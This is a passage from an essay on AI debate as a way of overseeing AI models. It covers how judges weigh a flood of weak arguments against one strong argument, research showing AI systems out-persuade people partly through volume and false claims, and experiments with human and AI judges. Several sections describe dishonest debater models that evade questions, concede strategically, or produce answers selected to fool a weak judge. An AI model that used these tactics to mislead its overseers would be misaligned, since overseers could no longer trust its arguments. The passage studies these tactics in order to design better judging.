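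Letting one answer cover a group gives the right result in both of the table's cases, but only if the flooder's claims can be grouped by a shared flaw, as they often can. *Gish Gallop*, a wiki article on the tactic, notes that many items in a gallop rephrase the same few points, so refuting one may refute several. If B shows that nine of A's observations depend on one unusual batch of cells, it can answer all nine in 60 words instead of 540.

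B could abuse this rule by grouping unrelated claims and dismissing them all as "merely circumstantial". A therefore needs a right of reply, which can be as short as naming one claim in the group that the objection doesn't address. The judge can then return that claim to the list. An honest debater whose arguments are independent can do this easily.

If the flooder's sixteen claims each have a different flaw, grouping doesn't help, and the judge again has twelve unanswered claims. The best fallback is the British Parliamentary rule, which gives each claim the weight its stated support deserves. A bare assertion from a debater whose other claims keep failing may deserve almost no weight. The judge should treat B's silence as a concession only when B had room to answer and the claim was important enough that B would have wanted to.

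### The instruction to judges in 2020

The recursive debates that Barnes and colleagues designed could end early, when no challenged objection remained. The rules then told the judge to assume two things:

- If the debaters had argued about a conceded objection, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.
- There was no obvious objection to any other claim that the judge would probably have accepted.

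The first assumption is that a concession is an admission, and the second is that a missing objection is a sign that the claim is sound. The team wrote that they were "pretty sure" judges should not update this way. The problem is that debaters decide what to raise and what to concede based on what will help them win rather than what is valid.

In their example, the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning, so it can improve its odds by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. Suppose it raises one with a 15% chance. The honest debater could challenge the objection and win 85% of the time, but if conceding this minor point would leave it with an 88% chance of winning overall, it should concede. The judge, following the instruction, then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although the judge would have rejected it 85% of the time if the honest debater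 had challenged it.

The second assumption can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and notices an objection that the judge would accept 80% of the time. Raising it would let the dishonest debater make the whole debate depend on it, which would cut the honest debater's chances to 80%. The honest debater is better off not raising it, and the judge wrongly concludes that no good objection exists.

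Barnes and colleagues could not fix this by choosing better numbers, because what the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and debaters decide when to concede by predicting what the judge will infer. Debaters will contest trivial points if judges treat concessions as very damaging, and will concede points they should have defended if judges treat concessions as harmless.

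Part of the problem comes from letting one objection decide the whole debate. A judge who weighs A's twelve arguments together can remove one that A concedes, so A has less reason to fight over a bad argument or to give up a good one. But the circularity remains to some degree in any debate with a length limit, since B will use its words where they are most likely to change the verdict.

### Telling a flood from an honest list

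The judge can learn more from how a debater responds to challenges than from how many arguments it makes. A debater who floods the judge with weak arguments tends to drop a claim once the opponent answers it and move on to another. In a Delaware case described by IP/DE, a blog about intellectual property litigation, the defendants' opening brief "inundated" a magistrate judge with arguments. The plaintiff disputed some of them, and the defendants did not mention those again in their next brief. A second judge, Connolly, held that a party does not normally give up an argument by leaving it out of a reply brief, because the court's rules do not require a reply and forbid repeating the opening brief. But he agreed that, in these circumstances, the defendants had implicitly conceded the points.

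Honest debaters also drop arguments, as they should when an objection is good, but they adjust their conclusion when they do. An honest A might say that it withdraws the temperature reading and now relies on eleven arguments. A flooder keeps counting the reading or says that it never mattered. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' rules predicted that a debater cornered on one point would start arguing that the point was irrelevant. The judge can prepare for this by asking A, before B responds, how much each argument matters.

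Repeating a point in new words is another sign. Saying that the treated cells "held more charge after 300 cycles" and "lost less capacity over 300 cycles" makes one observation look like two. The judge can ask whether a single fact, such as a faulty meter, would defeat both claims. An honest debater may also present overlapping evidence, but will usually admit the overlap when asked, because its case doesn't depend on hiding it.

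A flooder also has reason not to rank its arguments or name the best one. If it names one and B refutes it, the flooder has already conceded that the rest are weaker. Asking for the best argument adds few words to the debate, since naming it takes about 15 words and refuting it takes 60, while answering all twelve leftover claims would take 720.

An honest debater with many equally modest arguments may reply that none of them stands out. The judge shouldn't count this as a refusal, because the debater has committed itself to defending any of them, and the judge can pick one at random. The judge should be suspicious if the debater neither names a strongest argument nor says that they are all about equally strong.

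Evasion can look like a request for clarity. In one of Barnes and colleagues' early debates about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater did not want to answer, so it asked what "varying" meant and added another question. One such request is weak evidence of evasion, because some questions are unclear. The judge can restate the question and see whether the debater answers. Barnes and colleagues also suggested that if a debater will not say whether a claim is true, its opponent should be able to quote that refusal to stop it from relying on the claim later.

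Scott had a similar advantage over Gish on the radio. According to a passage quoted in the wiki article, she could stop him and ask whether a particular consequence should follow if one of his claims were true. Gish then had to deal with that claim before starting another. In timed speeches, Gish could make all his claims without interruption.

These signs are about the debater, who can flood in support of a true conclusion. If the judge decides that A is flooding, the judge should move the ratios for the unanswered claims close to 1, but not past it. The judge should still examine B's repeat test as carefully as if A had offered no list.

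## How the number of arguments sways people

A careful judge credits A's twelve arguments for their combined weight, not for their number. Experiments on persuasion suggest that most people don't do this, and that how they weigh arguments depends on how closely they read.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked paid online participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. Each participant then discussed the statement by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

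The AI systems also wrote far more than the debaters, averaging 294 words per reply compared with 54. They replied in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims that a fact-checker could look up fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. The restricted AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the unrestricted AI.

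In a linear fit across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average opinion change (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75).

### What the correlation can show

The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, each taken over many conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the figure does not show that counting claims would predict most of the variation in how far individual readers' views move.

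The experiment also does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers assigned participants to persuaders at random, but restricting the AI changed its number of claims, message length and speed together. Two other results suggest that the claims mattered. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

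The number of claims is not the whole explanation, though. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters' claims were individually more effective, or the debaters had other strengths.

The researchers do not establish why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The reason matters for a judge because only the last is plainly a mistake. Someone who hears 37 sound, independent reasons should usually change their view more than someone who hears 12.

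The results on accuracy are better evidence of a mistake. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, though a false claim should add nothing to a case. Participants apparently could not tell which claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is weak evidence, because an automated system decided which claims were accurate and its errors would weaken that correlation.

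*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than both.

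Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The average correlation between the number of claims and a strategy's effect was 0.76, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

Saying more also made some models less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Its listeners therefore heard more true claims and several times as many false ones. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more rather than the reason the model was persuasive. Another model told to fabricate information made slightly more false claims but was not significantly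 more persuasive.

A judge's instructions should therefore have the judge check what supports each claim and write down a likelihood ratio for it before looking at how many claims are on the list, rather than rely on an impression of which debater is honest. In the battery case, the judge would base the ratio for "the treated cells ran cooler" on the log and on how well temperature predicts cell life, and would not raise it because the claim is one of twelve.

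### Readers with little at stake

Psychologists were studying how the number of arguments affects persuasion by the 1980s. *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) discusses a shortcut in which people take a long message to be a strong one. It cites an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) that is still the standard evidence for this shortcut.

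In that experiment, students read a message in favour of a new compulsory exam before graduation. The message gave either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. According to *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary, some students learned that the exam would begin the next year, while others learned that it was ten years away and so would not affect them.

Students with nothing at stake were swayed only by the number of arguments. Catapano explains in *15 reasons you should read this article!* that those who expected to take the exam read more carefully. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

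The number of arguments does not always have a clear effect. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared three and nine arguments of moderate quality, and got some students involved by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect on any measure. Involved readers might well respond little to a longer list of middling arguments, but uninvolved readers should have responded more favorably to it.

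The weak arguments that backfired with involved readers may have been a different kind from those in the battery case. There, an argument with a ratio of 1.5 favours the additive a little, so six more of them, if independent, should help A. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that Petty and Cacioppo's measure of quality mixed up an argument's strength with how favourable its content was. A student who reads nine poor reasons for an exam may reasonably conclude that the writer has no good ones. That inference from bad arguments gives a judge no reason to penalise A for offering modest but genuine evidence.

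People also judge a person by how many arguments they give. In one of Catapano's own experiments, participants read either three or nine reasons for buying a brand of coffee. The longer list made its author seem more knowledgeable but also more biased. These impressions largely cancelled out, so participants who read nine reasons liked the coffee only slightly more and were no more interested in trying it. In another experiment, ten positive restaurant reviews by the same person were no more persuasive than one. In a follow-up with 969 people, suspicion rose as soon as there were two reviews, in a setting where 84% expected a reviewer to leave only one.

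Suspicion of a long list depends on what length is normal, so it may not protect a judge who is used to reading long lists. It is also irrelevant in an AI debate, where the rules assign A a side. The judge knows from the start that A is partisan, and learns nothing more about its motives from a twelfth argument. The judge's instructions should say that a long list is not evidence of expertise or bias.

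A judge who is paid to assess hundreds of debates about chemistry that will never affect them is much like the student whose exam is ten years away. Giving the judge a reason to care should make them more sensitive to the quality of the arguments, although careful readers make a different mistake.

### Irrelevant details

The dilution effect is the mistake of responding less to relevant information when it comes with irrelevant information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people in this line of research drew strong conclusions about a student's grades when told that he studied 3 or 31 hours a week, but weaker ones when they also heard irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept.

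Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people would do better if they had to justify their predictions. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average, and told them to answer 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they had no useful information. Half of the students expected to be interviewed afterwards about how they had formed their impressions. The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0.

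| Information about the student | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and further relevant facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the effect of the hours of study by almost half, and by more than four fifths when people expected to explain themselves in an interview. One participant decided that the student must be emotionally unstable, and so likely to get poor grades, because he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. People who expected an interview also responded more to additional relevant facts. Accountability made them use more of the information they were given, without making them better at recognising what was useful.

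Telling the judge to consider everything carefully and explain the verdict could therefore do harm. It would help A's twelve arguments get the credit they deserve, but it would also encourage the judge to find meaning in the fact that the additive is sold as an industrial lubricant. The judge should discard irrelevant points before writing any explanation. B should also leave out details about the laboratory's age and staff size when presenting its repeat test. A might even gain by bringing up such details itself, although these experiments did not test that.

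Researchers disagree about why dilution happens, and their explanations lead to different advice. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of ordinary conversation, which usually let people assume that whatever they are told is relevant. Debaters break those rules by including whatever might help them win, and judges can be told this in their instructions.

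Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the irrelevant details in the 1981 experiments made the person seem a poorer example of their type. For example, keeping plants does not fit the picture of someone who hardly studies. Irrelevant details that do fit can eliminate the dilution effect or reverse it, strengthening a prediction they have no bearing on. On this account, a judge should be as wary of irrelevant details that make a story more vivid as of those that clutter it.

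*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* found instead that people overestimated the strength of relevant evidence when it appeared alone, and were accurate when it appeared with irrelevant evidence. The researchers used simple perceptual stimuli and asked people to estimate likelihood ratios, so they could compare each answer with the correct one. If the same is true of arguments, the judge may give B's repeat test more than its ratio of 20 because it stands alone. The judge should then list what B has left unsaid, such as whether the laboratory used the right dose, before settling on a number.

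### When weak arguments add and when they subtract

In dilution experiments the extra information is irrelevant, whereas a debater's weak arguments at least point towards the conclusion. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested what happens when a persuader gives weak arguments of this kind together with a strong one. The weak arguments should make the case more persuasive if people add up the arguments' strengths, and less persuasive if they average them.

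In four experiments of 118 to 172 people each, participants read a short text in favour of a project and rated the project from 1 to 5. For a new railway line, the strong argument was that it would cut a 90-minute journey by 30 minutes. The weak arguments were that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. The table gives the average ratings and groups the extra arguments by how strong participants thought they were.

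| Project | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Extra arguments made a case more persuasive when they were moderately strong and less persuasive when they were clearly weak. The researchers had meant the extra arguments for the cultural centre to be weak, but reclassified them as moderate after seeing that participants thought they were fairly strong. They then designed the health-check experiment to test whether argument strength explained the difference, and the results supported this explanation.

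Simple averaging does not explain all of these results. In the health-check experiment, the moderate arguments had scored about 3.3 out of 5 for strength in a pretest, and the strong one had scored 4.6. If people averaged, adding the moderate arguments to the strong one should have made the case less convincing, but it made the case more convincing. People seem to count each argument in a case's favor if it is good enough and mark the case down if it is not.

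The clearly weak arguments for the health check were very weak. For example, one was that patients would get a free video about cholesterol, and another was that the visit would be a break from their daily routine. Obermaier and Koch suggest that participants may have seen these as irrelevant, which would make the result another case of dilution. They also always put the weak arguments before the strong one, and chose topics that few participants cared about. The experiments therefore do not show which side of the line a ratio of 1.5 would fall on. A's report of good results with a similar additive is closer to a moderate argument than to the free video, but a judge who knows no chemistry may not see it that way.

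Judges can have good reasons to mark a case down for its weak arguments. In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, one participant points out that someone who offers weak arguments may be bad at telling good from bad, which makes a hidden flaw in their best argument more likely. Another calls averaging a "lousy way to evaluate arguments" but an easy and fairly good way to evaluate whoever produces them. A's bad arguments, like a lie A is caught telling, should count only against A's other arguments that depend on A's word.

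### Counting, averaging and adding

An inattentive judge who counts arguments and an attentive one who averages them make opposite errors. The table applies both methods to the battery debate. All the arguments are independent, and B's repeat test has a ratio of 20 throughout. The averaging judge compares the average logarithm of the ratios on each side.

| A's arguments | Correct odds on the report | Counting favours | Averaging favours |
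|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve with a ratio of 1.5 | 6.5 to 1 for | A | B |
| Twelve with a ratio of 1 | 20 to 1 against | A | B |
| One with a ratio of 40 | 2 to 1 for | Neither | A |
| One with a ratio of 40 and eleven with a ratio of 1.1 | 5.7 to 1 for | A | B |

Under averaging, A can't win by adding worthless arguments, but A also loses with twelve honest ones and would still lose with a hundred more of the same strength. In the last row, A loses because it strengthened a case that was already winning. Real readers are less extreme. In the railway experiment, they gave the full set of arguments a rating much closer to that of the strong argument alone (3.75) than to that of the weak ones alone (2.70).

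The two errors are opposites, so warning a judge against one can push them into the other. A judge told not to be impressed by long lists may start to hold them against the debater. To guard against both errors, the judge can start with the strongest argument on each side, write down the odds, and then adjust them for the remaining arguments one at a time. If another argument for A makes the judge less convinced by A, they should be able to say what it revealed, for example that A had misread a log. Otherwise they are probably averaging. People also tend to miss when arguments share a source, so the judge should group overlapping arguments before starting.

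### From persuasion to judging a dispute

Most of these experiments measured how far people's opinions moved on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to renovate a swimming pool. They can show that the number of arguments has an effect, but seldom whether that effect is too large. Their stronger arguments were also the ones that offered benefits people wanted more, such as a railway saving passengers half an hour rather than giving them a quieter ride. The battery judge has to decide whether a claim is true, which doesn't depend on how desirable a longer-lasting battery would be.

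Persuasion experiments also usually lack an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could object to what they were told, but nobody who knew the subject answered the other 36 claims. Catapano describes an exception, a mock trial in which the prosecution and the defence each gave one, four or seven arguments. Participants thought the defendant guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did. So the number of arguments swayed people even when they heard both sides. The effects of two equally long lists might cancel out, but the battery judge has twelve arguments against one.

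The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading helps little in debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away and a developer may use it immediately as a training reward. The judge's pace may matter more. The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. A judge with a written transcript can stop and reread, but has little time to do so if thirteen arguments must be judged in ten minutes.

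The experiment with perceptual stimuli is the closest to the judge's task because its questions had correct answers and participants gave likelihood ratios instead of opinions. They combined the evidence accurately, which is a reason to ask a judge for ratios rather than an overall impression. However, they were combining one informative signal with an uninformative one, which is much easier than combining twelve arguments about a battery.

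## What AI debate experiments have measured

Experiments in which judges decide actual debates are closer to the task of weighing many weak arguments against one strong one than persuasion experiments are. They mainly measure how often the judge picks the right answer. Both debaters nearly always had the same amount of space, so most of the evidence on the number and strength of arguments is indirect.

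Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In most designs the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser does no better than guessing.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a little-known technology. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, non-experts recruited online, chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. Among the 92 judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those given a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

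The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not far above guessing. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate corrected some of these judges, but the group was still unreliable.

Combining judges helped a little more. When the researchers counted majority votes within groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

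*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that were given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people. But the AI judges may have been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19, so their higher score doesn't necessarily mean they weigh arguments better.

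Speaking order can also affect the verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2025 finding by Carro and colleagues that judges can favour the second speaker when debaters take turns. The second speaker can answer the opponent's latest argument immediately, while the first has to wait for the next round. In the 2026 debates, both sides wrote at the same time, which avoided this problem. In the battery debate, B would gain from speaking second, however strong or weak its repeat test was. If an experiment always put the long list first, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of speaking order for an effect of the number of arguments.

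### Reading-comprehension debates from 2022 to 2024

Most of the earlier experiments used difficult questions about short stories, with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave readers up to five minutes per judgement, with access to the story and to quotations supporting each answer. In half the conditions, readers also saw a written argument for each answer and a reply to each argument. The arguments made no significant difference to readers' accuracy.

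In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story being debated. Nineteen people, most of them experienced in competitive debating, took turns debating and judging. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short passages from it. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with one consultant. This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

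A year later, stronger models did produce an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table compares the three designs.

| Experiment | What the judge could read of the story | Limit on each debater | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
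|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Everything, within five minutes | One argument and one reply | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | 750 characters a turn | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 150 words a turn, three turns | 78% | 88% |

"Without debate" means that readers saw only quotations in the study by Parrish and colleagues, while the other studies used consultancy. Parrish and colleagues also let readers abstain, and readers did so about 7% to 8% of the time under the incentives shown here.

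Debate helped when the debaters had evidence that the judge could not look up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer from such results that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge assess it. B's repeat test would give the battery judge evidence, but the judge would still have to decide whether it outweighs twelve weak arguments. These experiments provide less evidence about whether debate helps with that decision.

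Judges in these experiments also weighed the whole transcript. In an update on similar work, Anthropic (2023) explained that it did not ask judges to focus on a single crux, which made the process less brittle but meant that some questions took an enormous amount of work to resolve. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how well people judge recursive debates.

### How the rules restrained flooding

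Michael and colleagues limited each turn to 750 characters, which would give A's twelve arguments about 62 characters each. Khan and colleagues' limit would give them about twelve words each. A debater could still make a dozen bare assertions but could not develop them, and the opponent had the same amount of room to answer.

Khan and colleagues adopted their word limit partly because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. In a tournament, they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer versions won more often. Kenton and colleagues later found the same bias in training.

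Both teams also used software that marked a quotation as genuine only if it matched the story word for word, so a debater could not invent a dozen passages and leave the opponent to disprove them. Debaters could still choose genuine passages that gave a false impression.

Michael and colleagues also gave judges a reason to stop reading. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who assigned it 80% would therefore gain from another round only if that round raised the figure to more than about 83%. Each extra round took points from the judge, as it would take some of the battery judge's ten minutes.

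Their data also show that more evidence did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates. Judges therefore saw 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates, yet they were right less often in consultancies. This comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity, because the consultant also chose all the evidence. It is still evidence against the idea that a judge is safer with more evidence from one side than with less evidence that an opponent has tried to refute.

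Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate when debaters presented only quotations, less accurate when they presented quotations with arguments, and least accurate when they presented only arguments. An argument can help a judge see why a quotation matters, but it also gives the dishonest side a way to explain the quotation away.

### What judges relied on

After their fourth experiment, Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, and 16 of the 21 replied. Of these, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Longer arguments were easier to judge according to 56%, while 38% said length made no difference.

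In the next experiment, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, using 32 questions and 578 judgements. They report that accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript stayed between 86% and 92% throughout this series of experiments, so tripling the length had at most a modest effect. Both sides always wrote to the same length, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one side writes much more than the other. It also doesn't show whether the longer arguments contained more points or just explained them better.

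Both teams read the transcripts of debates that a judge had decided wrongly and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| The honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
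| The debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |

The most common problem was that the honest side left out its best evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the story often contained a passage that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater did not use it. Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead. In such cases the judge could not weigh a strong argument against weak ones, because nobody had made the strong one. Few judges seem to have lost track of the debate because it contained too many points, although the word limits made that less likely.

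Debaters often failed to engage with each other. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges rated from 1 to 5 how well debaters responded to their opponents' arguments. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. A judge who counted quotations would have credited GPT-4 more than once for the same passage.

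Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish every lie, because honest debaters make mistakes. Judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway, so a correct answer could lose because of one bad argument. This happened in 8% of the wrongly decided debates, where the debater with the right answer said something false and the opponent exposed it. That is only two cases out of about two dozen.

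### Confident mistakes

Confident mistakes are more dangerous than hesitant ones, because a judge who is unsure can ask for more time. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Some had stopped too soon. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning.

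Khan and colleagues' human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Judges in the 2026 experiments on scientific discoveries were less cautious. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right only 75% of the time. Confidence was a useful signal in both, but similar ratings corresponded to different accuracy, so a developer would have to test how well a judge's confidence predicts accuracy on questions like the ones it will face.

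Arguments can also increase misplaced confidence. When Parrish and colleagues gave readers only a weak incentive to abstain, those who saw arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than those who saw only quotations. A stronger incentive removed most of this difference. The effects were small and not statistically significant, but they are consistent with the concern that a hurried judge may mistake a fluent argument for a sound one.

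Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate twice, swapping the positions of the two answers. Its verdict sometimes changed when only the positions had changed, and in some of these cases it was more than 98% confident both times. Running every debate in both orders can reveal this weakness.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

By 2026, researchers were asking when a stronger model's criticism helps a weaker AI judge that can already see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues had a proposer solve programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. A critic, another copy of the proposer's model, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

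The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts on programming tasks, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B model did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, the model mostly reported what each side had said.

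A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and found gains for five of eight pairings of models and subjects. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score for those five. Macro-F1 weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Subject and judge | Solution only | Solution and the proposer's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
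|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The judge did about as well with one critique as with a full debate. More speeches from the proposer alone sometimes lowered the judge's score. In both mathematics rows, the judge scored lower after reading the proposer's defence than after seeing only the solution. For gpt-oss-20B, the apparent benefit of debate in mathematics therefore only reverses the drop caused by the one-sided defence.

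As another control, the programming experiments used two independent consultants instead of one, but this still performed worse than debate. A second model helped when it could argue that the answer was wrong. If this carries over to the battery case, the judge would learn more from hearing B challenge one of A's arguments than from hearing A's case a second time.

A good critic can still mislead the judge. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right about a programming solution and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics get the harder questions wrong, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that their judges are "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. This conclusion is in tension with their finding that successful judges check claims for themselves, though a judge can perform the steps of checking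 and still defer to the critic.

Their critic was also free to agree with the proposer. A commenter objected that this made the critic the judge's assistant rather than the proposer's opponent. B must oppose the battery report whether or not it is true, so B's criticism is weaker evidence than criticism from a model that could have approved the report.

Experiments that assign debaters a side have had mixed results. In the 2026 debates about scientific discoveries, reading both sides raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

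### Whether extra rounds protect a misled judge

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, and Khan and colleagues found that weaker AI judges became less accurate after the second round. But the proposer's answers in these tests had not been selected for their ability to fool the judge, and training might select for that.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, imitated this pressure without training a model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then selected the solutions the judge was most likely to accept and measured how many were correct. On programming tasks with no critic, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding one critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and a rebuttal improved accuracy further.

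Extra rounds may therefore help a judge little with ordinary answers but more with answers chosen to deceive. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles, but they lowered accuracy on formal proofs, where the judge became more willing to accept the proposer's solutions. The main experiment used only 28 questions, and the researchers did not test whether the same pattern appears in full training.

One of its examples resembles a contest between many weak objections and a strong one. A program used a guessed formula for the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one critique, the critic tried several small cases, concluded that the formula happened to fit most of them, and gave general reasons for thinking it must fail elsewhere. The judge still put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. In another critique, the critic gave a network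 with two outer points, for which the formula produces 6, and said the right answer was 4. With this critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

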